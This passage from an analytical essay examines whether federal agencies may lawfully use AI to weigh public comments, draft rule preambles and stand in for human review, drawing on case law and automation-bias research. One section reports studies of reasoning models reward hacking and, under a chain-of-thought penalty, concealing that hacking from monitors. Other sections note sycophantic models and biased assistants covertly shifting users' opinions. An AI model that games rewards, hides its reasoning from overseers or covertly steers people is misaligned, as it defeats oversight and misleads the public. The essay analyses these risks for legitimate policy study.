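The best argument for treating AI as a private delegate is that a vendor could, in theory, regulate its own competitors through the model it trains, which is what the Court objected to businesses doing in *Carter Coal*. But the private nondelegation doctrine fits poorly when a department runs the model itself, because the doctrine concerns power held by someone outside government, and a model is not a person or a company. It would fit better if an agency paid a vendor to run the whole drafting process. Congress could try to avoid the doctrine by creating a public corporation to operate the system. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the passenger railroad, as part of the government because the political branches created it, control its board and supervise its budget. The doctrine would not apply to a corporation like that, but its directors would need proper appointments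 before they could issue rules.

A court could classify the AI system differently for different questions. It could treat the system as a tool when deciding who is responsible, so that the Secretary answers for the 250 feet, and still ask, as it would with an outside adviser, whether the Secretary made the choice. A Secretary who cannot explain why the rule requires 250 feet rather than 280 would be in much the same position as McDonald, who testified that he did not know why DOGE had kept a grant for encyclopedia entries on the Revolutionary era while ending others. McMahon counted that as evidence that McDonald had not made the decisions.

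## Whether AI can weigh public comments and give an agency's reasons

Besides choosing 250 feet, the Secretary of Transportation must consider public comments on the proposal and publish reasons for the final choice. McMahon left open whether officials may take such reasons from a language model. But judges have spent about eighty years working out what to require of an agency's reasons, and some of their rulings concern computers.

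### Reasons that hold up in court

The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a repeal. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It dropped the order in 1981, after a change of administration, because most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal because the department had not discussed requiring airbags instead. The justices held the repeal to the same standard as a new rule, so an agency that deletes regulations with a tool like SweetREX owes the public as good an explanation as one that writes them.

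According to the Court, a rule is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Pierce (2026) defends this demanding version of the duty and quotes its central requirement of a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

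Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the known failings of language models resemble these errors. If a model hallucinates a brake test, its explanation contradicts the evidence. A slanted prompt can make a model play down an important aspect of the problem, and a model that loses track of a long record may misstate it. Models have probably become better at handling long records, but a slanted prompt can still distort a good model's analysis.

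The test still leaves agencies considerable discretion. Bolinder (2026) stresses that judges should not block an action merely because it seems unwise, if the agency has explained it and connected it to the statute's purpose. Bolinder adds that judges must first decide whether the agency had the authority to act.

Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on court precedents about managers' duties to stop a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganization. The Supreme Court found that those precedents did not support the order and refused to consider whether another ground might. The Commission then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

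*Chenery* bars government lawyers from defending a rule in court with a better argument than the one the agency published, so arguments that a language model generated after publication would not count. But the case does not restrict who drafts the agency's reasons. *Chenery* alone would not prevent an agency from asking a model for arguments before publication and adopting the best one.

An agency might have a problem if the argument it published was not why it acted. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said that the census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused to accept a reason that seemed "contrived", although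 it thought an agency could lawfully add such a question for a genuine reason.

### The agency rather than the computer

Agencies have used computer models for decades to forecast pollution, traffic and costs. Courts allow this if the agency explains the model's assumptions and methods and gives what one court called a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges.

The best-known statement on agencies' use of computer models comes from *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The EPA had limited sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants after using a computer model of the electricity industry to compare versions of the limit. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit and listed the safeguards that made such modeling acceptable. The agency had to publish its data and assumptions, take comments on them and admit uncertainty. Ultimate responsibility for the policy had to remain "with the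 agency rather than the computer".

Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, how it prompted it, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. Agencies could do this, but the explanation would differ from the EPA's. The EPA could publish its assumptions about fuel prices, and a critic could substitute other prices and see how the results changed. A language model has no comparable list of assumptions. The agency can report how well the model did on tests, which is useful but does not show why the model's output favored 250 feet.

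The computer-model cases also apply better to some uses of AI than to others. An agency that uses an assistant to find that 12 percent of crashes involved brake failure is relying on the system for evidence, much as the EPA did. If the Secretary has chosen the distance and the model only writes up the Secretary's reasons, the department can argue that its drafting software, like a word processor, is not a "methodology".

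### Whether a person must do the reasoning

Ascher and Lewis argue more broadly that these duties together require substantive human involvement. They point out that the APA lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". Read with *State Farm*, those words show, in their view, that Congress expected agencies to reason through a problem, and an official who rubber-stamps a model's choice has not done so. The published reasons could then be contrived in the same sense as the Commerce Secretary's.

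They also raise due process, which disqualifies a decision-maker whose mind is "unalterably closed". As far as they know, no challenger has ever met that standard. They point out that even an opinionated official can change his mind, whereas a sycophantic model with the wrong prompt may be unable to question its instructions. This is their weakest argument, since the doctrine concerns the person who decides. A Secretary who reads the comments with an open mind does not become closed-minded by using drafting software that can't question its instructions.

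Jones and Ünel reply in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, from the same symposium on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, that the barrier is lower than it looks. Nothing in the APA prohibits agencies from using software to gather material, synthesize it or even recommend a policy. The agency must base the final rule on evidence, answer the significant comments and explain its decision coherently. If it ignores key evidence, the rule will fail whether a person or a model drafted it. If the rule meets these requirements on its face, they expect judges not to ask how the agency wrote it unless something outside the rule makes them suspicious.

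Bridget Dooling, a law professor who co-organized the symposium, takes a stricter view than either. In Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, she and Ascher summarize her position that an AI-drafted justification can never be lawful, because the decision-maker's duty to reason includes writing the reasons. The three views apply to the truck rule roughly as follows.

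| What the Secretary does | Dooling | Ascher and Lewis | Jones and Ünel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 250 feet and supplies the reasons, and the model writes the preamble | Unlawful | Left open, probably lawful | Lawful |
| Studies a model's comparison of three distances, picks one and revises the model's reasons | Unlawful | Probably lawful if the agency explains why it trusted the model | Lawful |
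| Signs the model's choice and its complete, accurate preamble without studying either | Unlawful | Unlawful | Would probably survive in court |
| Signs a preamble that depends on a brake test that never took place | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The most important disagreement is over the Secretary who signs a rule without studying it. Jones and Ünel do not recommend this, and their point is about what a judge will examine. They want AI to remain an analytical assistant, and they think an agency that chooses among three options from a model is in a stronger position than one that adopts a single proposal without explanation.

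Precedent supports their prediction. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC*, a 1978 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court held that judges generally may not add procedures beyond those the law requires. A court-made rule that humans must write the first draft would look like such an addition. Adam Crews, another contributor to the symposium, warns that today's judges will ask where the statute mentions AI, and that a lawsuit based on older disclosure precedents might lead them to overturn those precedents.

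Ascher and Lewis have an answer, at least for comments, because the statute already requires "consideration". A judge who asks whether anyone considered the comments is applying an existing duty. Their account of what officials owe is therefore the better one, though Jones and Ünel probably predict more accurately what most judges will notice. The gap between what officials owe and what judges notice depends largely on whether challengers can find out that an agency used AI. In the humanities case, it narrowed only because McMahon ordered a fuller search for documents.

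### What happens to 30,000 comments

By the end of November 2026, a proposed federal rule on school choice had drawn nearly 30,000 comments. *Federal school choice proposed rule draws nearly 30K comments* (Arundel, 2026) reports that critics warned the rule would harm public schools, while supporters asked for clarity about expanding access for certain groups of students. A tool that labeled each comment "support" or "oppose" would classify those supporters correctly but discard their questions, which the agency may need to answer.

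An agency usually sorts public comments to remove duplicates and off-topic material, groups the rest by argument, summarizes each group for the officials who decide, and drafts answers to the significant points. An AI model can do any of this work, but each step drops information that is then unavailable to the next. A comment discarded during sorting cannot be grouped, and if a summary omits an argument, the officials will not know to ask why the draft doesn't answer it.

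Most public figures on comment tools are about speed. DOGE's plan, for example, called for 0.01 seconds of review per comment, according to Ascher and Lewis. Such figures give little idea of how often the tools are wrong. Even a published accuracy rate could mislead. Suppose 300 of 30,000 comments raise a point that the agency has to answer. A tool that called every comment routine would be right 99 percent of the time but miss all 300.

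A more useful measure is the share of significant comments that the tool finds. Suppose a better tool flags 3,000 comments for staff to read and catches 285 of the 300 significant ones, or 95 percent. Any of the 15 it misses might still raise an "important aspect of the problem", and the agency could lose in court for failing to consider it. Ordinary spot checks would probably not reveal the missing comments. If staff read 500 random comments from the 27,000 the tool set aside, they have about a three in four chance of seeing none of the 15. Staff would learn more by mixing in comments they already know to be significant and counting how many the tool flags.

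Officials may rely on summaries of comments, and the D.C. Circuit has warned only that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis think a model's summaries could be skewed enough to do so, but they concede that the limits of this rule are unclear. Missing 15 minor comments at random would hardly count as severe skew, but missing every comment from truckers because they write informally might, particularly if the agency had never tested for it.

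### Compliance without engagement

Aida's objection in *Ticking the Boxes* would apply even to better models. She imagines HUD using AI to propose a repeal, analyze the comments and write the final notice, with a person checking each draft. From outside, the process might look better than usual, because HUD could answer more comments, individually and in more detail. But perhaps nobody at the agency would have read even the best comments in full, followed one up or discussed one with a colleague. Aida argues that written answers serve under the APA as evidence that someone has thought about the comments, and that this evidence is unreliable when writing takes little effort.

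The prompt can make this worse, for example if an agency tells a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the same order may develop doubts while writing. Aida thinks drafting a defense sometimes changes the drafter's mind, and that the agency loses this chance to reconsider even if a model writes only the first version.

Defenders of AI can answer that agencies were rarely so open-minded. Jones and Ünel describe agencies that all but finish a rule before asking for comments, and interest groups that comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Aida acknowledges similar scholarship but doubts that it gives a full account. Courts have a test for whether a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the public must have another chance to comment, and they would hardly need that test if agencies never changed their proposals. No one knows how often a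 drafter's doubts change a rule, so Aida's argument shows that something could be lost without showing how much.

Contractors are a harder comparison for her. Agencies frequently pay them to read and summarize comments, so officials already base decisions on summaries written by people outside the agency. Jones and Ünel say that AI mainly changes the scale and speed of this delegation. But it also changes the pattern of errors, because one model may misread every comment of a certain kind in the same way, while ten contractors will misread different comments. The model's error does more damage while it lasts, but it is easier to correct, since staff who discover it can fix the instructions and rerun all the comments that afternoon.

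Aida cautions people who find notice and comment too slow that AI could also weaken the case for simpler procedures. Their best argument is that notice and comment uses up agencies' time. If AI makes compliance quick, that argument is weaker, and the procedure may survive unchanged while agencies put less thought into it. However, if models come to choose the substance of rules better than people do, Aida would no longer insist on human drafting and would change the procedure to suit the models, perhaps with benchmark tests and expert review of the software.

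### Comments written with AI

Commenters can also use AI. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, describes asking the chatbot to write an objection to a Labor Department proposal. The result resembled a letter from an organized campaign, and the chatbot quickly turned it into a letter of support. Agencies already handle mass campaigns by grouping comments with similar wording. AI can defeat this method by wording one argument in ten thousand ways, although a language model that compares the comments' meanings might still group them.

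Fake comments are an older problem. In the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding on net neutrality, millions of comments carried the names of people who did not exist or had not sent them. Researchers working for the Administrative Conference later concluded that such comments were less likely to mislead an agency than one might expect, because agencies look for evidence. The Brookings essay warns that AI undermines this finding by making it easy to invent the evidence too. For example, a made-up brake test with a table of results is more likely to mislead an agency than a million copies of "I oppose this rule".

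At the time, Regulations.gov, where most agencies collect comments, used a test to block automated submissions through the website and limited approved bulk senders to 500 comments an hour. At that rate, a sender could match the school choice total in 60 hours unless the site's managers noticed and cut off access.

AI-written comments would be hard to count reliably, because detection tools make mistakes and many people edit a chatbot's draft until it is partly their own. The APA also doesn't require people to write their comments unaided. A trucker who knows why brakes overheat on mountain roads but has never written to an agency may send a much better comment with a chatbot's help. An agency that assumed every polished comment was fake would lose the trucker's evidence. It would do better to check the facts in a comment than to guess who wrote it, but checking takes the staff time that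 AI was supposed to save.

Aida fears that if agencies also use AI to answer comments, the process could end with machines "speaking" to machines. That would be poor public participation, although it might still turn up a useful fact.

AI also lets outsiders check an agency's reading of public comments. On EdTech's *Gen AI Transparency on Federal Regulations* (2025) recounts how, in 2023, the author's daughter had to open attached files one by one to work out who supported two Education Department policies. By 2025, AI had made this work far easier. For example, if an association finds 40 comments on brake temperature in a docket where an agency reported none, it can begin to build a lawsuit.

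### The Education Department's silence

On July 25, 2025, the legal group Student Defense asked the Education Department for contracts, policies, training materials and internal messages about AI at every stage of rulemaking. According to Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025), the department acknowledged the request within days, wrote in August that it had forwarded it to the relevant offices, then sent nothing more. The group sued on October 2 under the Freedom of Information Act.

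The suit asks for records and does not challenge a rule. It cites reports that agencies "may use" AI to review and answer comments, but these do not prove that this department did. A separate suit, filed on September 16 according to Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*, concerns comments on a single rule that narrowed student loan forgiveness for people in public service.

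By mid-June 2026, the group had not announced a ruling or any documents from either suit. In a press release that month, it said it was suing again and that the department had also failed to answer two more requests about rulemaking, sent in February. Such requests can produce records, such as those Democracy Forward obtained from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which confirm that officials there use AI to pick out guidance documents to repeal.

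Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find* reports that by July 1, 2026, federal judges in Massachusetts and Washington had struck down the loan rule because the department had no authority to impose the limits. The records therefore never came to matter. In the order of questions that Bolinder describes, authority comes first, so a judge can strike down a rule for lack of authority without learning who or what read the comments.

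### Whether a model's reasons are its real ones

If staff ask a model why it recommended 250 feet, it produces an answer the same way it produces any other text. Jones and Ünel point out that staff may have no way to confirm that the explanation reflects how the model reached its recommendation. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Elliot Ping, who reviewed the research for the symposium, called using these steps as explanations an interesting idea "still in its infancy".

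A model's written reasoning steps do contain useful information. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, found that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks far more effectively by reading its chain of thought than by watching only its actions and outputs. This works as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

Google has shown how training can undermine that condition. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by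 26 percent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and did not feed into any released model, and even at the end the model still mentioned most of its hacks. The model was also solving training tasks rather than writing regulations. Still, the result is a warning for agencies that buy models under a duty of neutrality. A vendor might train its model until the reasoning no longer mentions a politically awkward consideration, but that consideration could still affect the recommendations.

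An agency can check a model's stated reasons by running the same task again with one thing changed, a test nobody can run on an Administrator. For example, EPA may not consider cost when it sets the soot limit. Its staff could give a model the same health studies twenty times with an estimate of industry's costs and twenty times without it. If the model usually recommends 10 micrograms with the estimate and 9 without it, then cost is influencing the recommendation, even if every draft discusses only health.

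Officials' stated reasons are often no more candid. A political appointee may settle on a policy in a meeting, and lawyers then spend months writing the explanation most likely to survive in court. Few preambles would pass if the law required them to describe accurately how the decision was made. In *Costle*, the judges accepted that pressure from the President might lead an agency to choose a different rule, and that courts could not police this if the record supported the result. Judges normally presume that officials acted properly, and they look behind the published reasons only in unusual cases such as the census case.

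A preamble is therefore not unlawful merely because someone wrote it after the Secretary decided. When AI only drafts the preamble, the model's inner workings matter little, because the reasons that count are the Secretary's. A Secretary who chose a stopping distance of 250 feet after weighing crashes against the cost of brakes can check whether the draft reports that judgment correctly.

When AI is the recommender, there may be no such judgment to compare with the draft. The model might recommend 250 feet because of a slanted prompt, or because that distance was common in its training data, and then write a plausible argument about crashes. A Secretary who works through the argument and finds it convincing has his own reason for the rule, whatever led to the model's recommendation, but one who merely signs adopts an explanation that may be as contrived as the one for the census question.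 In the census case, the Commerce Secretary knew what he had wanted, and his staff's emails helped the judges find out, but it's possible that nobody in the department would ever know the real reason for the truck rule.

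## Whether human review of AI drafts amounts to a human decision

Officials who bring AI into rulemaking usually promise that people will check its output. The EPA says comment processing needs human supervision, and DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need lawyers and policy experts to do "substantial work", according to Ascher and Lewis. But this review can range from a month of argument to a signature, and courts have sometimes accepted an official's silence as approval.

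Review can amount to a human decision only if the reviewer was able to reject or rewrite the draft. That takes authority, time, knowledge and information. A reviewer who lacks any one of them may approve a draft that someone with all four would have rejected.

### Authority, knowledge and information

Michael McDonald, the acting chairman of the humanities endowment, lacked authority in practice, because DOGE rejected his request to spare some of the grants.

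DOGE limited reviewers' authority less openly in SweetREX, through the design of a form. HUD's records include instructions for staff to type only in the yellow cells, since the software would ignore changes anywhere else. Reviewers could keep or delete all or part of a section and make minor edits. But they were supposed to call for a substantial rewrite only "as a last resort", after ruling out full and partial deletion. Staff could still rewrite the draft documents later, but the software would already have built them around the deletions.

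A reviewer who knows the law can recognize a mistake that looks reasonable. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, Silver gives the example of a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, which he helped write, that stops companies from tying loan officers' pay to interest rates. The Bureau has since considered repealing it. A reviewer might approve the repeal as relief for lenders, but Silver warns that the underlying statute is far stricter than the rule and would apply automatically once the rule was gone. In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron describes errors that a HUD employee caught in the tool's reading of the law. An agency that has lost many of its lawyers has fewer people who can catch such errors.

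A reviewer needs to know what the AI system did, what staff asked it to do and how often it makes mistakes. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the explanations he received. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts along with the output, so they can tell whether someone steered the model toward a conclusion.

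Error rates are harder to supply. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyzes all the AI rules and guidelines of New York's courts. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, courts have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. But Williams found little research on how often the tools fail at legal work, how serious the failures are, or how easily they can be detected. The New York documents call for error rates and lists of uses to avoid, but neither exists, and the documents leave legal aid programs to track their own errors. An agency lawyer checking a preamble doesn't know the error rate either. If a model invents one citation in 20, the lawyer should check them all, but if it invents one in 20,000, the time would be better spent on the policy.

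### Twelve minutes for a proposal

Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE planned to give a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. In the slides for HUD, however, the 12 minutes is for lawyers' work on more than 100,000 comments. This comes to about 0.007 seconds per comment, which rounds to the 0.01 seconds that Ascher and Lewis also mention. The slides allow lawyers 30 minutes to draft the proposal documents and another 30 for the final rule.

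Either allowance is short. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,000 words in 12 minutes and 7,500 in 30. The soot rule's preamble ran to 200 pages. Even at 500 words a page, reading it once would take nearly seven hours, without checking any citations.

DOGE's figures were averages for one section of a regulation, and some sections are short or obsolete. Twelve minutes might be enough to confirm that a section merely repeats the statute. But DOGE also seems to have misjudged how much work a rule takes without AI. It assumed 36 hours of legal and policy work per section, which the tool would cut to 2.4. Silver recalls that seven lawyers and economists worked on the loan officer rule nearly full-time for more than a year, or about 14,000 hours. He accepts that a smaller team could write a repeal, but finds 36 hours "highly dubious".

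Reviewing the 700,000 comments on the soot limit would take just under two hours at 0.01 seconds each. At one minute each, it would take about 11,700 hours, which is 5.6 years of full-time work for one person. Agencies have never expected one official to do this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed what Silver calls an "army of contractors" to process the more than 1.4 million comments it received on its 2017 payday lending rule.

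Grouping duplicate comments greatly reduces how much staff must read. Suppose 95 percent of the soot comments were copies of form letters. Staff would then have 35,000 distinct comments to read, which would take five people about three weeks at a minute each. Ordinary software can match identical letters without judging what they mean. But if a nurse adds a paragraph about asthma admissions to a form letter, the software might file it with the rest, so it should also show staff any words that differ from the template.

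Sampling can reduce the work further. Suppose an AI tool sets aside 30,000 of the distinct comments as routine, and staff read 300 of those at random. If they find nothing significant, they can be 95 percent confident that the tool has wrongly set aside no more than about 1 percent, or 300 comments. Reading 3,000 and still finding nothing would lower the limit to about 30 comments. That would take 50 hours, which is feasible for an agency working on a major rule. Sampling cannot show which comments were wrongly set aside, though, so staff would still need to search separately for the kinds of evidence they most expect to matter.

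In *Some First Principles*, Ascher concludes from this problem that agencies should generate only as much AI text as their staff can properly review, and should avoid AI where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can readily check a model's interpretation of one court decision, but would struggle to verify AI output stating that a rule is consistent with all relevant precedent. Ascher has suggested elsewhere that reviewing an AI-drafted rule could require about as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. That is plausible for choosing a soot limit, which is mostly a matter of judgment, but less so for removing duplicate comments.

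### Reviewers who have time but do not use it

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took more effort or if they viewed AI favorably. On DOGE's form for SweetREX, reviewers who wanted to keep a section were asked to write more, which created the same kind of obstacle.

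Some groups are less likely than others to follow bad advice from an AI system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI system's recommendation was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public. The difference is statistically significant, but cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so it doesn't prove that training was the cause.

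*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why studies disagree about automation bias. Of the studies it covers, nine found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. The studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it.

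This is encouraging for review by agency lawyers, who know their subject and care about losing in court, but less so when a lawyer has 30 minutes per rule and a manager who wants "good enough". These experiments also mostly used questions with right answers. Automation bias would be harder to detect in a policy choice, because nobody can mark a reviewer wrong for accepting 250 feet instead of 280.

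Human judgment without AI is also flawed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, cites evidence of confirmation bias in human judges and extreme differences between them in asylum cases. It also cites studies of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgments toward it. A Secretary who first sees the stopping distance as "250 feet" in a finished draft may therefore stay close to that number, whether a model or an engineer wrote the draft.

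### Review as an excuse

If reviewers often miss errors, requiring review could make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight, including laws, official guidance and manuals. Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement nevertheless makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

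The Transportation Department's AI policy is open to this criticism because it makes an employee responsible for validation without guaranteeing time to do it. If an invented brake test reached a final rule, the department would know whom to blame, but the policy would have done little to prevent the mistake.

Green would let agencies use algorithms in high-stakes decisions only if they first justify each use in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. Before using a drafting tool, the Transportation Department might have to show that its lawyers can find errors in sample drafts in the time it plans to allow for review.

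Green's argument applies only partly to regulations. It focuses on decisions about individuals, such as a judge using a risk score to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A regulation normally takes months, and many people review it, including economists, White House staff and hostile commenters, any of whom might catch what the first reviewer missed. But each may assume that someone else has checked, and a plan to finish a draft in 30 days leaves them less time to look. Green's criticism therefore applies best to agencies that use AI to shorten the process and then cite the remaining reviewer as the safeguard.

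### What AI drafts do to the writer

The experiments on automation bias mostly concern advice. Other researchers have studied people working on AI-written text about politics, which is closer to editing a preamble.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,501 British adults responded to three statements each on political issues such as healthcare and immigration. For each statement, participants rated how far they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph. Participants edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

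The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, usually slightly. In 63 percent of cases they preferred it to their own, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers seemed more confident with AI, by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and more extreme in their political opinions, by 4.5 points. Most of the writers had said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

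An agency lawyer would probably edit more than these volunteers did, but a similar shift in a preamble could still make an agency sound surer of its evidence than it is. The defense of the soot rule depended on admitting uncertainty in the health studies, and a reviewer might approve a more confident version because it reads better.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about these distortions did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it. In another, telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues had more success using a separate scoring model to select less distorting drafts, but users were less willing to accept those drafts. An agency that chooses a drafting tool by how much its staff like the output might therefore choose one that distorts more.

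AI suggestions can also change what writers believe. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues reported two experiments with 2,582 people in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about social issues while a deliberately biased AI assistant offered to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

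Biased AI autocomplete shifted participants' opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, even when they did not accept the suggested text, and most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their views, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which many people already have firm opinions. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the researchers were surprised that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect.

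This complicates the case of a Secretary who studies a model's argument and sincerely agrees with it, because the model may have helped to produce that agreement. Staff memos persuade Secretaries too, and there is nothing wrong with being persuaded by a good argument. The worry is that a model may influence the Secretary in ways the Secretary doesn't notice.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this may happen. The study analyzed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in which AI suggestions appeared at the cursor, and found that writers moved from retrieving ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. A brake engineer starting from an empty page might remember a crash on a mountain road, but if shown a competent paragraph about highway braking, might only check whether it is correct.

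### Writing as thinking

Bridget Dooling's objection to AI-written preambles rests on a similar view of writing. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she notes that judges sometimes change their minds because an opinion that seemed right turns out not to "write". When they try to put their reasons into words, they find a gap and have to reconsider. An official who skips the writing can easily miss such a gap.

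Dooling thinks agencies owe the public more than a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises an automated process. The phrase implies that software runs the process and a person checks it, but rulemaking consists largely of value judgments that people should be making throughout. In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) applies the duty to write one's own reasons whether the draft comes from AI, a lobbyist, a contractor or a clerk. Dooling thinks even editing someone else's draft falls short of this duty, because a busy editor is tempted to accept its framing.

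In the experiments, people edited little and their opinions moved toward the AI system's position, which gives this last point some support but doesn't establish the legal conclusion. A preamble also contains passages, such as the history of earlier rules, where writing is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the policy. Dooling's argument is most convincing for the first draft of the reasons, when the agency has not yet worked out whether they are coherent.

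### Drafts by staff

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that Secretaries already sign documents that other people wrote. Dooling accepts that a Secretary need not draft a rule personally, because a rule is the product of the whole agency. Ascher adds in *Some First Principles* that rubber-stamping and overreliance on subordinates are familiar problems in any hierarchy, and that agencies can learn from how they manage junior staff.

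For the Secretary, reviewing a model's draft is much like reviewing a staff draft. A Secretary who signs either one unread has decided equally little, and needs the same authority, time, knowledge and information to review either one properly.

It holds less well for the rest of the department. When staff write the truck rule, at least one person has worked through the argument. If the Secretary asks why the rule doesn't allow 280 feet, that person can explain which options the team rejected and who objected. Silver emphasizes the exchanges between offices during drafting, which bring in unwritten knowledge that a model can't retrieve. If a model writes the draft and everyone else reviews it, the department may have ten reviewers but nobody who has worked through the argument.

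Staff also write drafts slowly. A team that takes six months to write a rule gives its superiors six months to ask questions, whereas a model can produce more drafts in a day than they can read in a year. Superiors developed the habit of trusting their staff's drafts when a draft took longer to write than to read.

Contractors are a closer comparison. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses Dooling and Rachel Potter's work on contractors in rulemaking and quotes law professor Jon Michaels's warning that contractors are "anxious to be retained" and so have reason to adopt the political priorities of agency chiefs. A sycophantic model's drafts could also favor those priorities, even though the model has no contract to lose. The precedent shows that agencies have tolerated outside drafting, but it is weak evidence that they were right to.

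### Better ways to review

Some indirect evidence supports having a person draft first and an AI system criticize the result. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the AI text distorted readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average was 6.0 if the researchers asked it to improve the text and 4.8 if they asked it to rewrite it. Writing first roughly halved the distortion. A model that only listed objections might cause even less, but the experiment did not test that. Having a person draft first also preserves the thinking that Dooling wants to protect, but agencies would lose much of the time they hoped to save.

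The AI system could instead offer several options rather than one draft. The Secretary would then have to choose, which makes it harder to sign without noticing that there was a choice. None of the experiments described here tests whether this improves review, and the list can still omit a better option, like the dust limit of 7. Ascher suggests asking a model the same question more than once, because differences between its answers can reveal uncertainty that a single draft would hide.

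An agency could also require reviewers to record their reasons for accepting a recommendation. The experiment with 2,784 people indirectly supports this, because participants made fewer corrections when correcting took extra effort. If deleting a regulation took as much explanation as keeping it, reviewers would have less incentive to accept a recommendation to delete. But they might paste in the model's own explanation, so a supervisor would have to question some of them about what they wrote.

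Planted errors would show whether reviewers are paying attention. Suppose the Transportation Department adds 20 false statements to a draft, and its lawyers find 12 of them along with 9 genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the lawyers catch 60 percent of both, so the draft probably contained about 15 genuine mistakes, of which about 6 remain. Someone would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before publication. Researchers measure automation bias similarly, by giving people AI advice that the researchers know is wrong, as in the West Point experiment. This research supports using planted errors to measure reviewers' attention, but it doesn't show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful.

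Most planted errors would be factual, because those are easy to invent and to score. A lawyer could find all 20 without asking whether 250 feet is the right distance. To test whether reviewers question the distance itself, the department could give them a draft that leaves out the evidence for 280 feet and see whether anyone asks for it.

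## Records, audits and legislative votes as checks on AI-drafted rules

An agency can plant errors in AI drafts to test how well its staff review them, but people outside the agency often can't tell whether AI was used to draft a rule.

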